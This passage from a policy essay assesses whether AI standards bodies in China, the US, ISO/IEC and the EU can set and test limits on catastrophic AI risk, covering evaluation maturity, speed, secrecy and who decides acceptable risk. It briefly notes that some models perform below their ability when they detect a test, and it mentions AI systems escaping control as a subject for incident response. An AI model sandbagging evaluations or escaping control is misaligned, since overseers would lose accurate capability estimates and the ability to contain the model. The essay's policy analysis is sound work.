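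The code is more specific about the duties of a frontier developer than any standard from the four bodies. It is voluntary, but the obligations behind it are law, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who breach them. Like NIST's draft, the code leaves the developer to propose where the unacceptable tier begins, but under the code a regulator can challenge that proposal.

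The code is temporary under EU law. Article 55 of the Act allows providers to rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", and the Act also provides for the Commission to request standards on general-purpose models. Lawmakers therefore intend a standards body to take over this work eventually, but JTC 21 has not yet started it.

### The four bodies on the five tests

In these ratings, "strong" means a body has shown the quality in work on catastrophic risk. "Partial" means it has the quality to a limited extent or has used it only for other risks.

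| Test | TC260 | NIST | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Partial: the head of its AI group directs a laboratory that tests for help with weapons | Strong: CAISI helped build a chemistry test and can draw on security agencies | Partial: it has written on controllability, but not on weapons | Partial: more than 1,000 experts, working on high-risk uses |
| Speed | Partial: new guidance two months after the Hugging Face incident, but almost two years for a standard | Partial: practices on control incidents in three months, but AI 800-1 unfinished since 2024 | Weak: more than three years from project approval to 42001 | Weak: missed its August 2025 date and needed emergency measures |
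| Access to sensitive information | Weak: no reported access to classified knowledge or unpublished test results | Strong: agreements with developers allow classified testing without safeguards | Weak: national bodies from rival states, including the US, China and Russia, comment on drafts | Weak: drafts go to a public enquiry |
| Authority to decide acceptable risk | Partial: the internet regulator steers it, and its standard sets limits for content but not weapons | Weak: the NSA sets the government's threshold for hacking | Weak: 42001 leaves the criteria to each organisation | Partial: it works at the Commission's request, which covers only high-risk uses |
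| Legal force | Partial: chatbot providers must meet its standard before launch, but the standard has no weapons test | Weak: its guidance is voluntary, and California only requires developers to describe how they approach standards | Weak: governments need not adopt its standards | Partial: cited standards give a presumption of conformity, but not for systemic risk |

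## Can standards keep up with frontier AI, and can catastrophic-risk rules do without them?

None of the four bodies does well on all five tests, which gives critics a reason to keep standards bodies away from catastrophic risk altogether. The critics have a strong case against letting committees set limits on what a model may be able to do, but a much weaker one against standards for how developers assess risks, keep records and give outside evaluators access. Rules on catastrophic risk need that kind of detail, although a regulator could also write it.

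### Immature measurement

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established, and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to others. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. Their case study was fairness in language models, and they don't claim that it represents every AI risk. Fairness is probably easier to standardise than weapons uplift, because researchers had studied biased algorithms for years before chatbots arrived.

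Tests for dangerous capabilities are less mature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score. Testers may also underestimate a model's capabilities by giving it fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will.

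Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. This suggests that standard tests already have a modest use in clearing weak models quickly and sending the rest to specialists. That would only work if the tests captured what the models can do, and some models perform below their ability when they detect a test.

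*Open Problems* also supports a broader reply to the immaturity objection, because it attributes fewer than a quarter of its 39 unresolved problems to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. That proportion is only a rough guide, since the list isn't meant to be exhaustive. Most of the other problems arise because established risk management fits frontier AI badly, or because companies don't apply what experts already agree on. Standards bodies could work on some of these now. But one of the problems without consensus is how to make capability tests valid and reproducible, which a committee would need to solve before it could set a threshold.

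### Ten doublings in three years

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, whose interviewees thought this too slow for the newest AI problems. AI models can change a lot in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that the time horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

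At that pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a three-year project would span 10 doublings, a 1,024-fold increase. If models could handle one-hour tasks when the committee started, they would handle tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, when it published the standard. An 18-month project would span five doublings, a 32-fold increase.

The pace was slower in earlier years and may change again. In 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, and at that rate a three-year project would still span about five doublings. A committee that chose its test questions at the start could therefore publish a test that no longer distinguishes one new model from another. The calculation doesn't show that uplift would grow a thousandfold, because a time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure help with weapons.

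Standards bodies have ways to move faster. ISO and IEC can approve a specification that an outside organisation has already written. Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that a committee can also reopen a standard before its usual five-year review. But Roberts and Ziosi argue that these procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result. Wider participation can slow the work. Some interviewees said that newcomers had done so by reopening questions on which the committee had nearly agreed.

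A better answer is to standardise things that age slowly. A rule that developers must retest a model after each major gain in ability, using the best tools available, would make as much sense after ten doublings as before, unlike a rule that names one benchmark and a pass mark. Roberts and Ziosi recommend process standards for this reason. But as ISO/IEC 42001 shows, a company can follow every step of a process and still not look for a particular danger.

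### Weapons knowledge and open drafts

Fort argues that SC 42's members mostly lack deep AI expertise because they are general standards organisations whose job is to represent the views of people in their own countries. According to the interviews, several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standards process, so the committees also lack many of the people who have tested frontier models.

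Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to divide audits by sensitivity. Private auditors would run standard benchmarks, which require no more access than an ordinary user has. Public auditors with security clearances would handle critical risks and could examine a model's inner workings. A consensus committee is poorly suited to the work proposed for public auditors. CEN and CENELEC restrict their working documents to participants, but their rules protect copyright and the privacy of discussions, and the drafts become public at the enquiry stage.

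A committee could avoid much of this difficulty by standardising how a test is run without publishing its questions, much as Scale AI kept its chemistry test questions private. The committee could specify how many people an uplift experiment needs, what the comparison group may use and who may see the results. Another organisation would still have to write the questions, keep them secret and replace them as models improved, and the committee would have to trust that organisation's work.

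### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Members of a standards committee have to argue on technical grounds, and many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that this approach suits questions of value. One cited the American "four-fifths rule", under which a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. The interviewee said a standard based on that rule would be illegal to use in the UK. Choosing an acceptable probability of mass death would be even harder to present as a technical matter.

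In other dangerous industries, regulators set such limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems* notes that the FAA, rather than individual companies, sets the aviation limit. Yet it omits regulators when it lists who should work out how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI, naming only developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. The aviation example suggests that regulators should have the main role.

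Industry's influence strengthens the objection. ISO gives each country one vote, but some interviewees said that large technology companies affect several votes by placing experts on several national committees. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominated work on the EU's AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, release minutes and working documents, and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to see the law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It said industry's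 central role was justified because the work needs industry's expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). This clears the Commission's conduct but doesn't show that the committee is balanced. The survey is also weak evidence of balance, because the Commission has no official statistics, the committee's membership list omits employers, and "independents" might include consultants with industry clients. Counting experts is also a poor measure of influence if some of them work on standards full time.

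The Commission's better defence is that public institutions have the final say, since EU governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after the Commission has reviewed and accepted it. But the Commission also says it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. So if the law set no limit on catastrophic risk, a limit that a committee wrote into a technical clause might receive little political scrutiny.

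### What rules would lose without standards

Fort argues that regulators need specific and technically feasible standards to assess compliance objectively and enforce their rules. Suppose a law tells developers to "manage severe risk". One company reports that its risk is "moderate", and another reports a 2% chance of serious harm. An inspector can't tell which model is safer or whether either company has broken the law. Even the EU's code of practice leaves some of this problem unsolved, because it lets developers express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. *Open Problems* finds little specific guidance on how to do so in a way that helps people make decisions.

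Regulators need common tests and records, but they don't have to get them from a standards body. The FAA published its own limit, and the independent experts who wrote the EU code finished well before JTC 21. A regulator that works without a standards body has to find the expertise itself, and companies may face different rules in every country.

That is one reason to want international standards. Scholefield and colleagues review several authors who think a treaty is unrealistic in the near term and would rather build on voluntary agreements and existing institutions, including standards bodies. World Trade Organization rules help by encouraging countries to base their technical regulations on international standards. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that these rules contain broad exceptions, and the EU has already declined to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. Agreeing on a weapons threshold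 would be much harder. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development of the largest models if the risks were unacceptable.

Supporters can also argue that a standard written before good practice exists helps create it. ISO/IEC 42001 is some evidence for this, because companies including Anthropic have begun to use it, but interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that few international AI standards are widely adopted. An AI company's product will still work if the company ignores a safety standard, unlike a train built to a non-standard gauge, which can't use other companies' tracks. A regulator or a customer therefore usually has to insist that AI companies follow the standard.

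An early standard could also entrench a poor measure. For example, many developers assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as a competitor's model. If every company used its rivals' latest models as the baseline, each release could look harmless while the total risk kept rising.

### The Oxford comparison

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison led by researchers at the University of Oxford, provides the most direct evidence on what standards could add. It examines the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, in which the companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The researchers chose these five because they were among the most established, not because they were the best.

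They compared the frameworks with four main texts: ISO 31000 on risk management in general, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety and ISO 14971 on medical devices. They went through the stages of risk management, from assigning responsibility to reducing risks, and found gaps in both the frameworks and the texts.

| Stage | Gaps in the company frameworks | Gaps in the standards |
|---|---|---|
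| Responsibility and reporting | Most are unclear about the resources for safety work | The general texts do not explicitly cover incident reporting and rarely include outside stress tests |
| Setting limits | Few thresholds come with a justification or a link to likelihood and severity | They assume a known use, which a general-purpose model lacks |
| Finding risks | Many concentrate on a fixed list of dangers | They name few techniques, and little research has applied these to frontier AI |
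| Analysing risks | It is unclear how test results translate into a level of risk | They rarely provide for quick early tests that trigger deeper ones |
| Reducing risks | Few explain how the company will put its safeguards in place | They rarely mention AI-specific safeguards such as filtering misuse |

The companies' side of the problem is clearest in their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Most of the frameworks described a catastrophe to avoid but did not estimate its likelihood or specify what likelihood would be acceptable. It was also unclear whether a given level meant the same amount of risk for cyberattacks as for biological weapons.

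These findings support the case for process standards. A committee doesn't need to know how much uplift is too much to require a company to explain its threshold, say how certain it is and reassess the risk after adding safeguards. Such a standard would also change companies' practice, since few of them had published all of this. But the comparison provides no evidence that standards bodies could set the thresholds themselves. The ideas specific to frontier AI came from the companies, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

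Ziosi and colleagues worked from published documents, and they acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They didn't test whether companies that follow a standard are safer than those that don't. They conclude that standards have much to offer, but some of them work for organisations that develop or promote standards, including the Standards Council of Canada.

### Proposals to divide the work

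Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to write general rules and partner with faster organisations that would supply the technical detail. For example, a standard that requires developers to evaluate their models might refer to a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. MLCommons already has a formal link with SC 42, but links between government safety institutes and standards bodies appeared weak. For weapons risks the institutes would be the better partners, because a consortium would let companies help write the tests their own models must pass. Roberts and Ziosi leave open who should set the limits.

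Fort would give safety institutes a larger role and proposes three groups of countries for different kinds of standard:

- The United States and like-minded governments would agree on matters such as safety thresholds. Fort rates this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy.
- The United States and China, perhaps with others, would agree on procedures such as incident response plans. This group scores medium on speed and legitimacy and high on expertise.
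- SC 42, with its wide membership, would handle terminology and shared technical methods. It scores high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

The ratings are Fort's own judgements from 2024. Most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff. The first group is also poorly suited to setting thresholds, because it has the least legitimacy and this is the decision that most needs public consent. Each government could instead set its own limit and use the group to compare test results.

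Scholefield and colleagues put the limits in a treaty and give the most sensitive tests to public institutes. They think an institute may be able to run its deepest tests only on models developed in its own country, so governments would have to accept one another's results. Standards could help by making the tests and records comparable.

These proposals don't specify when a method is settled enough for a committee to adopt. A committee could reasonably wait until several institutes have tested the same model separately and reached similar results. For weapons-related tests, the institutes could share the questions among themselves and give the committee only the method.

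### Whether this could work in China

China has no single official safety institute, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five organisations that together do similar work, including TC260 and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory could develop tests, the CAC could set the limits and TC260 could turn the results into requirements. The laboratory's director already chairs TC260's AI security group, so the partnership that Roberts and Ziosi found lacking elsewhere partly exists in China.

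TC260 also publishes committee technical documents, which are quicker to produce than national standards. A technical document could describe a test that needs frequent revision, and a national standard could require developers to use the latest version.

Sensitive testing would be harder to arrange. The CAC could in principle add a weapons test to its existing assessment of chatbots before launch. But no Chinese institution is publicly known to have access like CAISI's to unreleased models and classified knowledge. An assessment before public launch would also come too late for a model that is dangerous during internal testing.

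Independence is another difficulty. The CAC would set the limit, steer the committee that wrote the test and judge the results, so few outsiders could find a mistake. Independent laboratories could repeat some of the tests, but they would need access to the models and permission to report failures.

Cooperation with other countries would probably have to start with procedures. Fort expects China to be reluctant to join a forum made up mainly of American allies, and the United States to be suspicious of China's role in standards. Incident response plans are a more realistic subject than weapons thresholds, because two governments can agree, without revealing what they know about weapons, on when to warn each other about an AI system that has escaped control.
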